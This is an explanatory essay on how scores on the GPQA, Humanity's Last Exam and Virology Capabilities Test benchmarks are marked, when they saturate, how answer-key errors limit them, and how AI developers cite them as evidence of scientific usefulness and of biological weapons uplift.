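# Expert-question benchmarks as evidence of research usefulness and weapons uplift

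## The three tests and how they are scored

Expert-question benchmarks are exams for AI language models. Specialists write a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and each model gets a percentage score. AI companies and independent testers run these exams on new models because the answers are easy to mark and the scores are easy to compare across models and years. People with doctorates or years of laboratory work write the hardest sets, and the best models now match or outscore such people on several of them.

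Commentators conclude from those scores that a model which answers doctoral-level questions in chemistry or biology can help chemists and biologists do science, and that it can also help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Either conclusion may be right, but neither follows directly from an exam score, and it is unclear how much can be inferred from a high score about a model's usefulness to a scientist or an attacker. Much of the argument rests on three benchmarks: GPQA, a set of science questions; Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a much broader academic set; and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of laboratory troubleshooting problems. Their makers had different aims, and their marking rules differ enough that 50% on one is not equivalent to 50% on another.

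A score is hard to interpret on its own, so it is usually compared with an *expert baseline*, the score that human specialists reached on the same questions under stated conditions. Those conditions include whether the specialists could search the web and whether they answered questions from their own subfield or another.

*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the best alternative, usually the internet alone. If 10 of 50 students complete a laboratory procedure with only the internet, and 15 of another 50 complete it with the internet and a model, the uplift is ten percentage points. An expert-question benchmark doesn't test people working with a model, so it cannot measure uplift directly. A model could outscore every specialist on the benchmark without improving the students' results, or score below the specialists and still help the students a great deal,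 since they have no specialist to ask.

### GPQA

David Rein and colleagues introduced GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) in November 2023. Steel, a site that lists benchmarks and scores, describes the main set as 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that people with doctorates in those fields wrote and checked. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25% on average. "Google-proof" means that skilled people from outside the field still tend to fail after more than half an hour with unrestricted web access. Klu's *GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A)* lists three versions: an extended set of 546 questions, the main set of 448, and Diamond, a subset of 198 chosen for difficulty and quality. Companies and testers mostly publish Diamond scores.

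Rein and colleagues designed GPQA with scalable oversight in mind, the problem of how people can supervise an AI system when they can't check its answers themselves. Experiments on this problem need questions with a known right answer that the human supervisor cannot find alone. Typically, a non-expert plays the supervisor and a model offers answers and arguments. The researchers, who have the answer key, then check whether the supervisor ends up believing the right answer. A question set is valuable for this work if experts do much better on it than non-experts. On GPQA, experts scored 65%, while skilled non-experts scored 34% even with web access. The questions did not need to resemble a scientist's daily work to serve this purpose. GPQA still caught on as a measure of scientific ability, and LabIndex, a catalogue of AI benchmarks, lists it among the most widely adopted science tests of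 2024 and 2025.

The 65% expert score is used more widely than it should be. Excluding answers that the experts themselves later recognised as clear mistakes raises it to 74%. Steel gives a human score of about 69%. LabIndex quotes 65% for Diamond, but also puts a model score of 94.3% at 24 points above the experts, which implies an expert score of about 70%. Experts should score somewhat above 65% on Diamond, because a subset picked for quality will tend to leave out questions on which experts disagree with the answer key. Yet Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a widely read leaderboard, lists the 65% beside the models' Diamond results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led that table in late October 2026 with 96.3%, which is 31 points above the experts if they score 65% and 26 points above if they score 70%.

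When GPQA was introduced, the best model was GPT-4, which scored 39%, a little above the non-experts. Scores rose from there to 96.3% in just under three years. A model's score depends somewhat on who runs the test. Google reported 86.4% on Diamond for its Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Epoch AI, a research institute that reruns the test under its own standard conditions, got 84.8%, a difference of three questions out of 198. The top score published by Vals AI, another independent tester, was 95.45% at the start of September 2026, close to the ceiling that faulty questions probably impose.

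### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training models, released HLE in January 2025. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) argue that existing exams had become too easy, pointing out that leading models already scored above 90% on MMLU, a popular test that spans many academic subjects. A benchmark with scores that high is saturated, meaning that its scores no longer separate the strongest models. The researchers set out to build the final closed-ended academic exam. In a closed-ended exam, every question has one definite answer that a marker can verify.

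Nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions. Most of the contributors were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. A $500,000 prize pool and an offer of co-authorship helped attract them. Before human review, the organisers tested each question on several leading models and rejected any that the models could answer. They kept a multiple-choice question only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. Of more than 70,000 logged attempts, about 13,000 produced a question that stumped the models. People with graduate degrees then reviewed those questions in two rounds, and 2,500 reached the public set. The organisers also keep a private set to check whether a model does well only because its developer trained it on the public questions.

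Mathematics accounts for 41% of the exam, biology and medicine for 11%, and chemistry for 7%. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, with five or more options, and the rest require an exact short answer. About 14% of all questions include an image. For example, one published ecology question describes a small, paired oval bone near a hummingbird's tail, in the sheet of tendon where a tail muscle attaches. It ends, "How many paired tendons are supported by this sesamoid bone? Answer with a number." A bird anatomist may know the answer, but few other biologists would know it or ever need to.

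A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, marks the answers, so that a fraction and its decimal equivalent both count. There is no partial credit, and a model that answers "I don't know" gets the same zero as one that gives a confident wrong answer. HLE shares this feature with most benchmarks, and *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* criticises it. Phan and colleagues measured overconfidence separately by having each model state how sure it was of each answer. The error between stated confidence and actual accuracy was above 70% for every model in their first table.

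The first scores on HLE were very low: 2.7% for GPT-4o, 8.0% for o1, and 13.4% for o3-mini on the questions without images. This is largely because the organisers had removed questions that models of the day could answer. Phan and colleagues warn against reading small movements near zero as progress. GPQA filtered its questions by testing them on people with a search engine, so its filter did not hold down GPT-4's first score, which was 39%. A jump from 3% to 25% on HLE is therefore hard to compare with a jump of the same size on GPQA.

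In January 2026, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors published a revised paper in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, which adds models released after the exam. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.6% and GPT-5 scored 25.3%. The table lists these newer models separately because their developers could have seen the public questions. In September 2026 the organisers launched HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions, and by November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 80.2% on it. The 25.3% and 80.2% scores are not directly comparable because the question sets differ, but scores are clearly rising.

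Unlike GPQA, HLE has no expert baseline, and its results tables list only models. The specialist who wrote each question knew the answer, but anyone who took the whole exam would presumably fail most of it outside their own field. When the organisers describe a gap between models and the "expert human frontier", they are comparing a single model with the pooled knowledge of about a thousand people. That gap is worth tracking, but it does not show how a model compares with any individual scientist a laboratory could hire.

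Phan and colleagues write that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions, but "it would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities". This is because the exam consists of structured academic problems, while research is open-ended. The exam provides even less evidence about weapons, because the organisers barred any question related to weapons of mass destruction. A reader who takes a high HLE score as a sign of danger is therefore inferring it from general knowledge of biology, chemistry and many other subjects, of which mathematics is the largest.

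### The Virology Capabilities Test

VCT is the only one of the three tests whose makers had misuse in mind from the start. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, built it with researchers from the Center for AI Safety and others, and published the first results in April 2025. Virology is dual-use because someone could also use the skills needed for vaccine and antiviral work to cause harm. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains the reasoning behind the test. Most exams check whether a model can retrieve facts, but much of laboratory work is finding out why an experiment failed. That takes tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people mostly gain through practice or from colleagues.

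The questions imitate a conversation with such a colleague. Each one describes an experiment, and the examinee has to work out what went wrong or what to do next. Sixty-eight virologists, with almost six years of experience on average, contributed more than 500 questions from their laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then removed the questions that non-experts could answer with a web search, leaving 322, of which 221 include an image. The set covers methods with dual-use potential and some closely related ones. It leaves out general molecular and cell biology, as well as a small portion of virology that SecureBio judged too hazardous. All the techniques are standard ones that researchers use every day, and SecureBio notes that the test does not measure hazardousness as such.

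For the expert baseline, each virologist answered only questions in their declared areas of expertise. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) notes that they also had internet access. Even under these generous conditions, they averaged only 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole benchmark. Most accounts, including the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52*, give these two scores together, but they refer to different selections of questions. Running the model on each virologist's own subset gives a fairer comparison. On that measure, o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists, Gemini 2.5 Pro 81%, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 75%. The first model to beat the median expert was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had released in February 2024, more than a year before the results came out.

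Practising virologists get only a fifth of the questions in their own specialities right, partly because of the marking rule and partly because the key records what a few virologists agreed was the right way to deal with each problem. SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse than it had expected at identifying the consensus of their field, and that models are surprisingly good at it because their training text contains the scattered views of many specialists. This seems reasonable, but it means that the baseline measures one person's answers against a panel's, and a competent virologist whose laboratory does things differently may lose marks for it.

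Scores have risen since, but more slowly than on the other two tests. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on the full set. This was the highest score SecureBio had recorded and was above that of every expert who had taken the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro had been the first model to outscore all the experts. The newest figures come from VCT-V2, a revised edition from July 2026 with 279 questions. The AI company Reflection used the 107 questions without images to compare its own model with twelve others, all of them open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the highest score as 56.4%, by GLM-5.2, and the expert reference as 21.1%. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the questions changed and the images are missing. They do show that open-weight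 models, which no company can withdraw, now commonly score more than twice the expert figure.

Two related benchmarks often appear alongside VCT in companies' safety reports. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a multiple-choice test of hazardous, mostly theoretical knowledge. OpenAI's o1 scored around 87% on it, against 60% for experts, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests the skills of a biology research assistant, such as interpreting figures and finding errors in protocols. Ho and Berg point out that FutureHouse did not design it to measure dangerous capabilities.

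### What all-or-nothing marking does to a gap

A GPQA question has one right option and an HLE question one right answer. VCT in its usual format works differently. Each question comes with a list of statements, between four and ten of them in VCT-V2, and the examinee must select every correct statement and no incorrect one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* writes the rule as a formula:

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

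Here N is the number of questions, Sᵢ is the set of correct statements for question i, and Ŝᵢ is the set the model selected. The bracketed term equals 1 if the two sets match exactly and 0 otherwise. Someone who judges five of six statements correctly gets zero, the same as someone who judges none correctly. In Reflection's runs, a refusal also counts as zero, so a model that refuses to answer can get the same score as one that doesn't know the answers.

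The rule has a large effect on how far apart two examinees appear to be. Suppose a question has six statements and the examinee judges each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole question right is then p⁶, so p is the sixth root of the score. A score of 22%, roughly the experts' average, corresponds to a p of about 78%, and a score of 44%, roughly o3's, corresponds to about 87%. Under this assumption, the model gets twice as many whole questions right as the experts do, while its accuracy on single statements is nine or ten percentage points higher.

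The number of statements also affects the score. The table repeats the calculation for shorter and longer lists, and adds the score someone would get by tossing a coin for each statement.

| Statements per question | Accuracy per statement behind a score of 22% | Accuracy per statement behind a score of 44% | Score from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68% | 81% | 6.3% |
| 6 | 78% | 87% | 1.6% |
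| 10 | 86% | 92% | 0.1% |

The last column is included because raw scores on these tests are not directly comparable. A score of 22% would be worse than guessing on GPQA but is far better than guessing on VCT. If the assumption of independence is even roughly correct, the virologists who scored 22% on VCT were right about most of the statements they judged.

Errors on the statements under one question are probably not fully independent. The statements concern the same experiment, and a virologist who misreads it will likely get several wrong together. The accuracy per statement behind a score of 22% would then be lower than 78%. Errors could also be spread more evenly across questions than chance would produce. If every failed question contained just one wrong answer among its six statements, the experts would be right on 87% of statements and o3 on 91%, and the gap would shrink to less than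 four points. Only the statement-by-statement answers could show which of these cases is closest to the truth.

The right measure depends on how the advice will be used. All-or-nothing marking suits procedures where one bad step ruins the result, because advice that is five-sixths correct may be worth nothing. It is too harsh for a researcher who treats the model's list as suggestions and can test them one at a time. For that researcher, a model that is right on 87% of statements is somewhat more useful than a colleague who is right on 78%, but not twice as useful.

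The rule also distorts trends. With six statements per question, raising accuracy per statement from 78% to 87% adds 22 points to the whole-question score. A further rise to 97% would add almost 40 points, bringing the score to 83%. Whole-question scores would therefore rise faster and faster even if accuracy per statement improved at a steady pace. By the same arithmetic, the increase from o3's 43.8% in April 2025 to 52.0% for the pre-release GPT-5.5 a year later corresponds to a rise from about 87% to about 90% per statement.

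## What it means for a test to be saturated

People call a test saturated in three situations. Scores may have reached the ceiling, which is the highest mark anyone could realistically get. They may have passed the expert baseline. Or they may have passed a threshold, a score the developer chose in advance as the point where it will treat a model differently, for example by adding safeguards against misuse. Scores on one test can reach these points years apart. The test stops separating the strongest models only when scores reach the ceiling, and this is saturation in the strict sense.

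GPQA Diamond is at the ceiling, with the best scores around 95% to 96%, well above the expert baseline. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models, so it has archived its *GPQA Diamond* page. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls the test "clearly saturated".

Scores on HLE can still rise. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61.4% on its text-only questions in September 2026. HLE has no expert baseline to compare that score with, and because it excludes questions about weapons of mass destruction, it would be an odd choice for setting a misuse threshold.

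VCT shows most clearly how the three meanings differ. The best scores are more than twice the virologists' average but far from 100%, so the test is saturated relative to the expert baseline but not the ceiling. Whether it is saturated relative to a threshold depends on where a developer sets the threshold. The first model to beat the median virologist came out in February 2024, and the first to beat the best virologist came out two years later.

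### How large a lead has to be

GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, a small sample of all the hard science questions that its writers could have asked. Two equally able models will get slightly different scores because one happens to know a few more of the answers. The standard error gives the typical size of this luck:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the model's score and n is the number of questions. At 95% on 198 questions, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, or about three questions. Luck moves a score by less than two standard errors about 95% of the time, so a model that scores 95% could have a true ability anywhere from about 92% to 98%.

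Comparing two models is harder because chance affects both scores. The standard error of the difference between two models near 95% is about 2.2 points, so one has to lead by more than four points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. At the top of the Vals AI table, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has 95.45% and GPT-5.6 Sol has 95.20%. Vals AI describes two ways of asking each question, with and without worked examples, and the published scores are consistent with an average of the two. If Vals AI does average them, the quarter-point lead is one answer out of 396. By the formula above, the leader's score isn't reliably different from those of the next 23 models, the lowest of which has 90.91%.

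This calculation somewhat overstates the error, because it treats the two models as if they had answered different questions. They answered the same ones, and a question that both get right or both get wrong doesn't help show which is better. Suppose two models each miss ten questions and seven of those are the same. They then differ on only six questions, and the standard error of the difference falls from 2.2 points to about 1.2. Models near the ceiling are likely to share misses, since they will all fail the hardest questions and the faulty ones. But a lead of a quarter of a point is still well within this smaller error. When two models differ on six questions, one has to get all six right, for a lead of three points, to pass the usual statistical test.

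Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% in its "Xhigh" setting and 96.1% in its "Max" setting. Max is nominally the stronger setting, but its lower score is unsurprising if differences of this size are noise.

Scores from different testers are even harder to compare. Epoch AI uses GPQA Diamond to show that testers often run the same benchmark with different prompts and settings. It also finds that the biggest source of evaluation errors, particularly for new models, is faults in the services testers use to access the models. The standard error doesn't account for either problem. Astra's lead of about one point over the best model on the Vals AI table is therefore very little evidence of a real difference, even before accounting for chance in both scores.

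### How wrong answer keys lower the ceiling

The highest score attainable with correct answers is usually below 100%, because answer keys contain mistakes. If a share e of the keyed answers is wrong, someone who answers every question correctly scores about 1 − e. With 5% wrong, that person scores about 95% and looks worse than a model that has learned to repeat the errors.

GPQA's experts agreed with the answer key 74% of the time, not counting mistakes they recognised as their own, so e could be as high as 26% for the full collection. It should be much lower for Diamond, which keeps only questions that both expert validators got right or, in some cases, that one got right and the other missed through a clear mistake. A faulty question can still get through if an expert picks the keyed answer for the wrong reason.

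GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% and so disagrees with the answer key on about seven questions. At most about seven can therefore have keys that it can't match. More questions could be faulty, because a mistake in a question doesn't always prevent a good answer. For example, one GPQA physics question misuses a technical term, but an expert who checked it could see how to reach the keyed answer by eliminating the other options. Near the ceiling, a model may also gain points by predicting the mistakes that question writers tend to make, which isn't the skill GPQA was meant to measure.

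All-or-nothing marking makes VCT more sensitive to errors in the key. On a question with six statements, a perfect virologist scores zero if any one of them is mislabeled in the key. If 2% of statements were mislabeled at random, the ceiling would be 0.98⁶, or about 89%. With 5% it would be about 74%. The best score on the revised edition is 56%, and the ceiling would be that low only if about one statement in eleven were mislabeled, so the models are probably still some way below it.

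Error rates that high do occur in virology questions. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed from MMLU, the older general exam. That figure does not apply to VCT, which has separate questions, but it shows that a test can become standard while much of its answer key for one subject is unreliable.

### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

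In July 2025 FutureHouse, the research organisation behind LAB-Bench, reported that 29 ± 3.7% of HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions had keyed answers that published research directly contradicts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how FutureHouse ran its own literature-search agent, Crow, on all 321 questions, and independent specialists also assessed the answers. The literature supported about 50% of the keyed answers. For the remaining 20% or so, the verdict depended on how one read the question.

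One of the contradicted answers is to a question about which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002 as a share of all terrestrial matter. The answer key gives oganesson, and scientists have only ever made a handful of atoms of it. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, that some chemists don't think it behaves like a noble gas, and that papers on the Earth's noble gases don't count it as terrestrial matter. It also called the question trivia rather than doctoral-level research.

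FutureHouse blamed the way the organisers had selected questions. Requiring every question to stump leading models encouraged trick questions, and reviewers did not have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions, HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

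The explanation is plausible. A model that answers a question correctly will "fail" it if the key is wrong, so a filter that keeps only failed questions lets nearly every faulty one through. Suppose that only 5% of the roughly 70,000 attempts, or 3,500, had a wrong key, and that the models failed all of them. Faulty questions would then make up 27% of the roughly 13,000 that reached human review. The reviewers will have caught some of the errors, but a modest error rate among submissions could still become a large one in the exam. GPQA's filter was safer in this respect because it also required experts to agree with the key.

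In September 2025 Phan and colleagues revised their paper in response. Their further review of biology, chemistry and health questions found that experts disagreed with the answer key on about 18%. They argued that this is normal for difficult expert material, since physicians often disagree about complex health topics. The rate rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, a rule they consider closer to FutureHouse's method. The two sides therefore roughly agreed on how often an expert objects to a keyed answer, and differed more on how much one objection should count.

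Neither figure is exactly the share of wrong answers. An expert may disagree with a correct answer, and a published paper that contradicts the answer key may be wrong. FutureHouse also relied partly on its own product. Even so, if 18% to 29% of the answers were wrong, the ceiling for these subjects would be between 71% and 82%. The audits covered only chemistry, biology and medicine, which make up less than a fifth of HLE, so they didn't show whether the other subjects had the same problem.

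Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) have since checked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside specialists assessed each question, the team compared the answer key with eight attempts by each of several models, and the team's own experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions as they stood, revised 1,143, and classed 689 as uncertain. The team also corrected the written explanations that accompany the answers, which do not affect a model's score, so the 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers. In mathematics, the exam's largest subject, 37% of the questions that failed the first check had an invalid answer, about the same share as in biology and medicine.

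The scores give a better idea of how many errors matter. The researchers ran the same models on the text-only questions from the original and corrected exams, and most models scored 8 to 10 points higher on the corrected version. On the questions whose wording or answer the team had changed, they gained 30 to 40 points, with GPT-5.2 rising from 14% to 52%. For most models, the overall gain is about 26% of the gain on the changed questions, which implies that those questions make up about a quarter of the text-only exam.

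Some of this gain may be artificial. The team used models' answers as supporting evidence when deciding on corrections, which could bias the new answer key towards answers that models tend to give. Alibaba's own Qwen models were also among those tested. The corrections did not change the models' ranking, though, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed first, with its lead over GPT-5.2 narrowing from seven points to five.

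If these corrections are mostly right, Claude Opus 5.5's 61.4% is closer to the ceiling than it looks. Claude Opus 4.6 matched the original key on a fifth of the changed questions. A model that did the same and answered every sound text-only question correctly would score about 79%. The ceiling would be lower still if many of the uncertain questions are also faulty. HLE could therefore saturate at a score that seems to leave plenty of room for improvement. The organisers' refined subset, HLE-Diamond, should have a higher ceiling if the refinement removed faulty questions.

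### How common saturation is, and what delays it

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines 60 text-based benchmarks, including GPQA and HLE but not VCT. It defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling. It calls a benchmark stagnated when the scores are indistinguishable but still far from the ceiling, because a better kind of model could spread them out again. The definition of saturation leaves out human performance, since a test can still distinguish between models after they have all outscored the experts.

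To measure saturation, they take the gap between the best and the fifth-best model and divide it by the standard error of the difference. Calling the result R, they compute an index:

S = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the top five are bunched together and close to 0 when they are spread out. A score of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 0.9 or more as very high. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

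"Nearly half are saturated" is a fair summary of those numbers, but the index can overstate saturation in two ways. First, it measures only how closely the top scores are bunched. The researchers use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so five models bunched at 40% can count as highly saturated, even though this would be stagnation by their own definition. Second, they replace the number of questions in the standard error with its square root so that large tests don't dominate the results, which makes the assumed effect of chance much larger. For GPQA Diamond, the top five scores on the Vals AI table give an index of 0.97 (very high) by their formula, but 0.64 (moderate) with the ordinary standard error. On a 2,500-question exam with the leaders around 40%, their formula would give high saturation whenever the top five were within about six points of each other, compared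 with one point using the ordinary standard error.

Akhtar and colleagues then looked for design features that delay saturation. Age and size had the most consistent effects:

| Feature | What the comparison found |
|---|---|
| Age | 43% of benchmarks under two years old were saturated, against 55% of those over five years old; the trend was not statistically significant |
| Number of questions | Larger tests were less saturated |
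| Private questions | No meaningful difference between 8 private and 52 public benchmarks |
| Open-ended answers | No meaningful difference from multiple choice and other closed formats |
| Expert authors | Less saturated than crowdsourced tests of similar age, though age may still explain part of this |
| Several languages | Less saturated at first sight, but these tests were also newer |

The effect of size is partly built into the index, since more questions mean a smaller standard error and a lower S for the same gap. Test designers should still benefit from using more questions. With 2,000 questions, GPQA Diamond would have a standard error of about half a point at a score of 95%, and a two-point lead could be distinguished from noise. Eight benchmarks are too few to rule out a modest benefit from keeping questions private.

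Epoch AI expects little further use from standard benchmarks, whose questions are text-only, easy to grade, and answerable by experts within hours. It suggests dropping at least one of those features, for instance by adding images, setting much longer tasks, or posing problems that no human has solved. VCT already includes images, which may be one reason its scores have risen more slowly than GPQA's.

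Akhtar and colleagues call saturation neutral, because scores near the ceiling may mean that models have mastered the task. It becomes a problem when noise or a narrow range of questions hides real differences between models. GPQA Diamond still separates weaker models from stronger ones. Scores in the Vals AI table run from 27% to 95%, and a 30-point gap between two models means as much now as it did when the test was new.

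Developers and testers can no longer rank the leading models by their GPQA scores. This doesn't show that GPQA measured the wrong thing, because its questions test scientific ability as well or as badly as they did when GPT-4 scored 39%. If they test it well, several models now have that ability.

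## How the same scores are read as scientific ability and as danger

OpenAI relied on expert-question benchmarks in both the launch post and the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model "a major advance for scientific discovery, mathematics, and health" and lists 96.0% on GPQA Diamond and 57.2% on HLE among its academic results. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's risks and safety tests, OpenAI uses scores on four sets of biology questions, including VCT, to decide that the model might help a novice create a biological threat.

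### Scores as evidence of usefulness

GPQA and HLE do little to support the claim of a major advance. On GPQA Diamond, Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 94.6%. Astra got about three more questions right, which could easily be chance, and it beat Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash by about one question. On HLE, with tools allowed, the three Claude models in OpenAI's table scored between 63.6% and 65.0%, all higher than Astra.

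The same post contains better evidence. On Terminal-Bench Science, where models carry out scientific tasks on a computer, Astra scored 64.6% and Sol 22.4%. Astra also helped to prove two new results on the gaps between prime numbers, which OpenAI published. In biology and chemistry, the fields that matter most for weapons, Astra's gains over Sol were much smaller. Scores rose from 59.9% to 60.3% on LifeSciBench, from 47.4% to 49.3% on MedChemBench, and from 32.3% to 37.1% on GeneBench Pro.

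OpenAI left Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of the comparison on those three tests because the models refuse most of the questions. OpenAI doesn't explain the refusals, but safeguards against biological misuse are the likely reason. If so, OpenAI is presenting good answers to these questions as a benefit to scientists, while Anthropic considers many of the same questions too risky to answer and uses safeguards to block them.

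### Scores as evidence of danger

OpenAI's safety policy has a level called High for models that can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. OpenAI thinks one of the main obstacles for a novice is learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, so it tests models on these skills with four question sets. For each set, it chooses a threshold based on how well experts did. The table shows the results for three of the sets.

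| Question set | Questions | Expert threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, short-answer version | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

The virology set is VCT under an older name. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes VCT as an updated version of OpenAI's virology test, and the question count and marking rule in the Astra card match VCT's. ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, but OpenAI turned its multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones, which makes them harder and more realistic.

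The threshold for virology and ProtocolQA is roughly the score of an expert who does better than 80% of the others. For the tacit knowledge set, it is a group score, which OpenAI calculates from the most common expert answer to each question.

The last column counts refusals as correct, which gives an upper bound on the score. This is useful because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some biology questions, and a refusal hides whether the model knows the answer. On the tacit knowledge set, the adjustment determines whether Astra reaches the threshold of 48. Astra got 38 of the 60 questions right and refused or only partly answered another 16. It reaches the threshold if it knew the answers to at least ten of those 16, which is quite possible but can't be confirmed from the score alone.

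The fourth set, TroubleshootingBench, tests whether models can find and fix real errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI reports that Astra exceeded the threshold on every set except ProtocolQA. The company concludes that it should treat Astra as High as a precaution, and adds that laboratory studies of uplift may eventually change this. It also draws on red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful help from a model, and on outside tests. Outside tests can also be question sets. For example, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* used VCT and two others. For a higher level, Critical, OpenAI uses four separate tests of biological prediction and design, and Astra scored below the threshold on all of them.

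OpenAI says two of the sets on which Astra exceeded the threshold may be saturated, and it is considering retiring them. On the virology set, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in April 2025, well above the 31% threshold, so passing it doesn't distinguish Astra from a model more than a year older.

### How much of the evidence came from question sets

Anthropic made a similar decision in May 2025, when it turned on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for Claude Opus 4. These protections were designed for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not claim that Claude Opus 4 was that capable. In the passage that Ho and Berg quote, it cites continued improvements in relevant knowledge and capabilities, and says that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

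LAB-Bench and VCT were both part of the evidence. Anthropic described VCT as saturated because its model had scored above the expert baseline. Ho and Berg use "saturated" only for scores near the ceiling, and they think Anthropic was probably wrong to apply it to VCT.

Ho and Berg also counted how many of each developer's biological risk evaluations were benchmarks, by which they mean closed-ended questions with automatic grading.

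| Developer and model | Evaluations | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 4 | 80% |

With so few evaluations, the percentages depend heavily on the definitions. Anthropic ran four parts of LAB-Bench, which Ho and Berg count as one benchmark. Counting them separately would raise Anthropic's share to 7 of 13, or 54%. OpenAI's share would rise to 75% if the definition included automatically graded open-ended questions. The count also gives every evaluation the same weight, although a company may rely on some much more than others. Anthropic's other evaluations included three uplift trials or red-teaming exercises, which could easily have mattered more to its decision than a LAB-Bench score.

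These developers are also among the most open. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) places the reports on these models among the most detailed that companies published that spring. Ho and Berg looked at eight developers. They found that Meta gave almost no details of its tests, and they knew of no published biological risk evaluations from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

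Ho and Berg consider VCT substantially more informative about risk than LAB-Bench or WMDP, because it targets practical knowledge that would matter for work with animal viruses. They think WMDP's questions are closer to a science quiz. ProtocolQA's question writers add errors to published protocols and ask what went wrong. Ho and Berg doubt that these errors resemble real ones, and point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. A scientist could do the same, so this second objection also weakens ProtocolQA as a measure of research usefulness.

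Some tests of scientific ability are also treated as safety tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, distinguishes tests of scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous knowledge and the automation of laboratory or weapons work, but classes them all as biological safety evaluations. Ho and Berg include GPQA's biology questions in a chart of biological risk benchmarks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) lists HLE among eight biosecurity-relevant task sets, although HLE bans questions about weapons.

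### A forecast tied to a VCT score

Some experts have estimated numerically how much danger such scores indicate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate.

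The researchers asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. The researchers then asked for new estimates under thirteen scenarios in which AI had reached some capability by early 2026. In the scenario where a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on VCT, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

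Most participants didn't expect a model to match the best team until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. When participants estimated that the yearly risk would be 1.5% if this happened, they were imagining a world in which AI had developed much faster than they expected. They would reasonably have assumed that it was ahead of schedule in many other ways, and raised their estimates to account for all of them. Nobody can tell how much of the increase was due to virology troubleshooting itself, so the survey doesn't support the conclusion that the risk actually rose that high.

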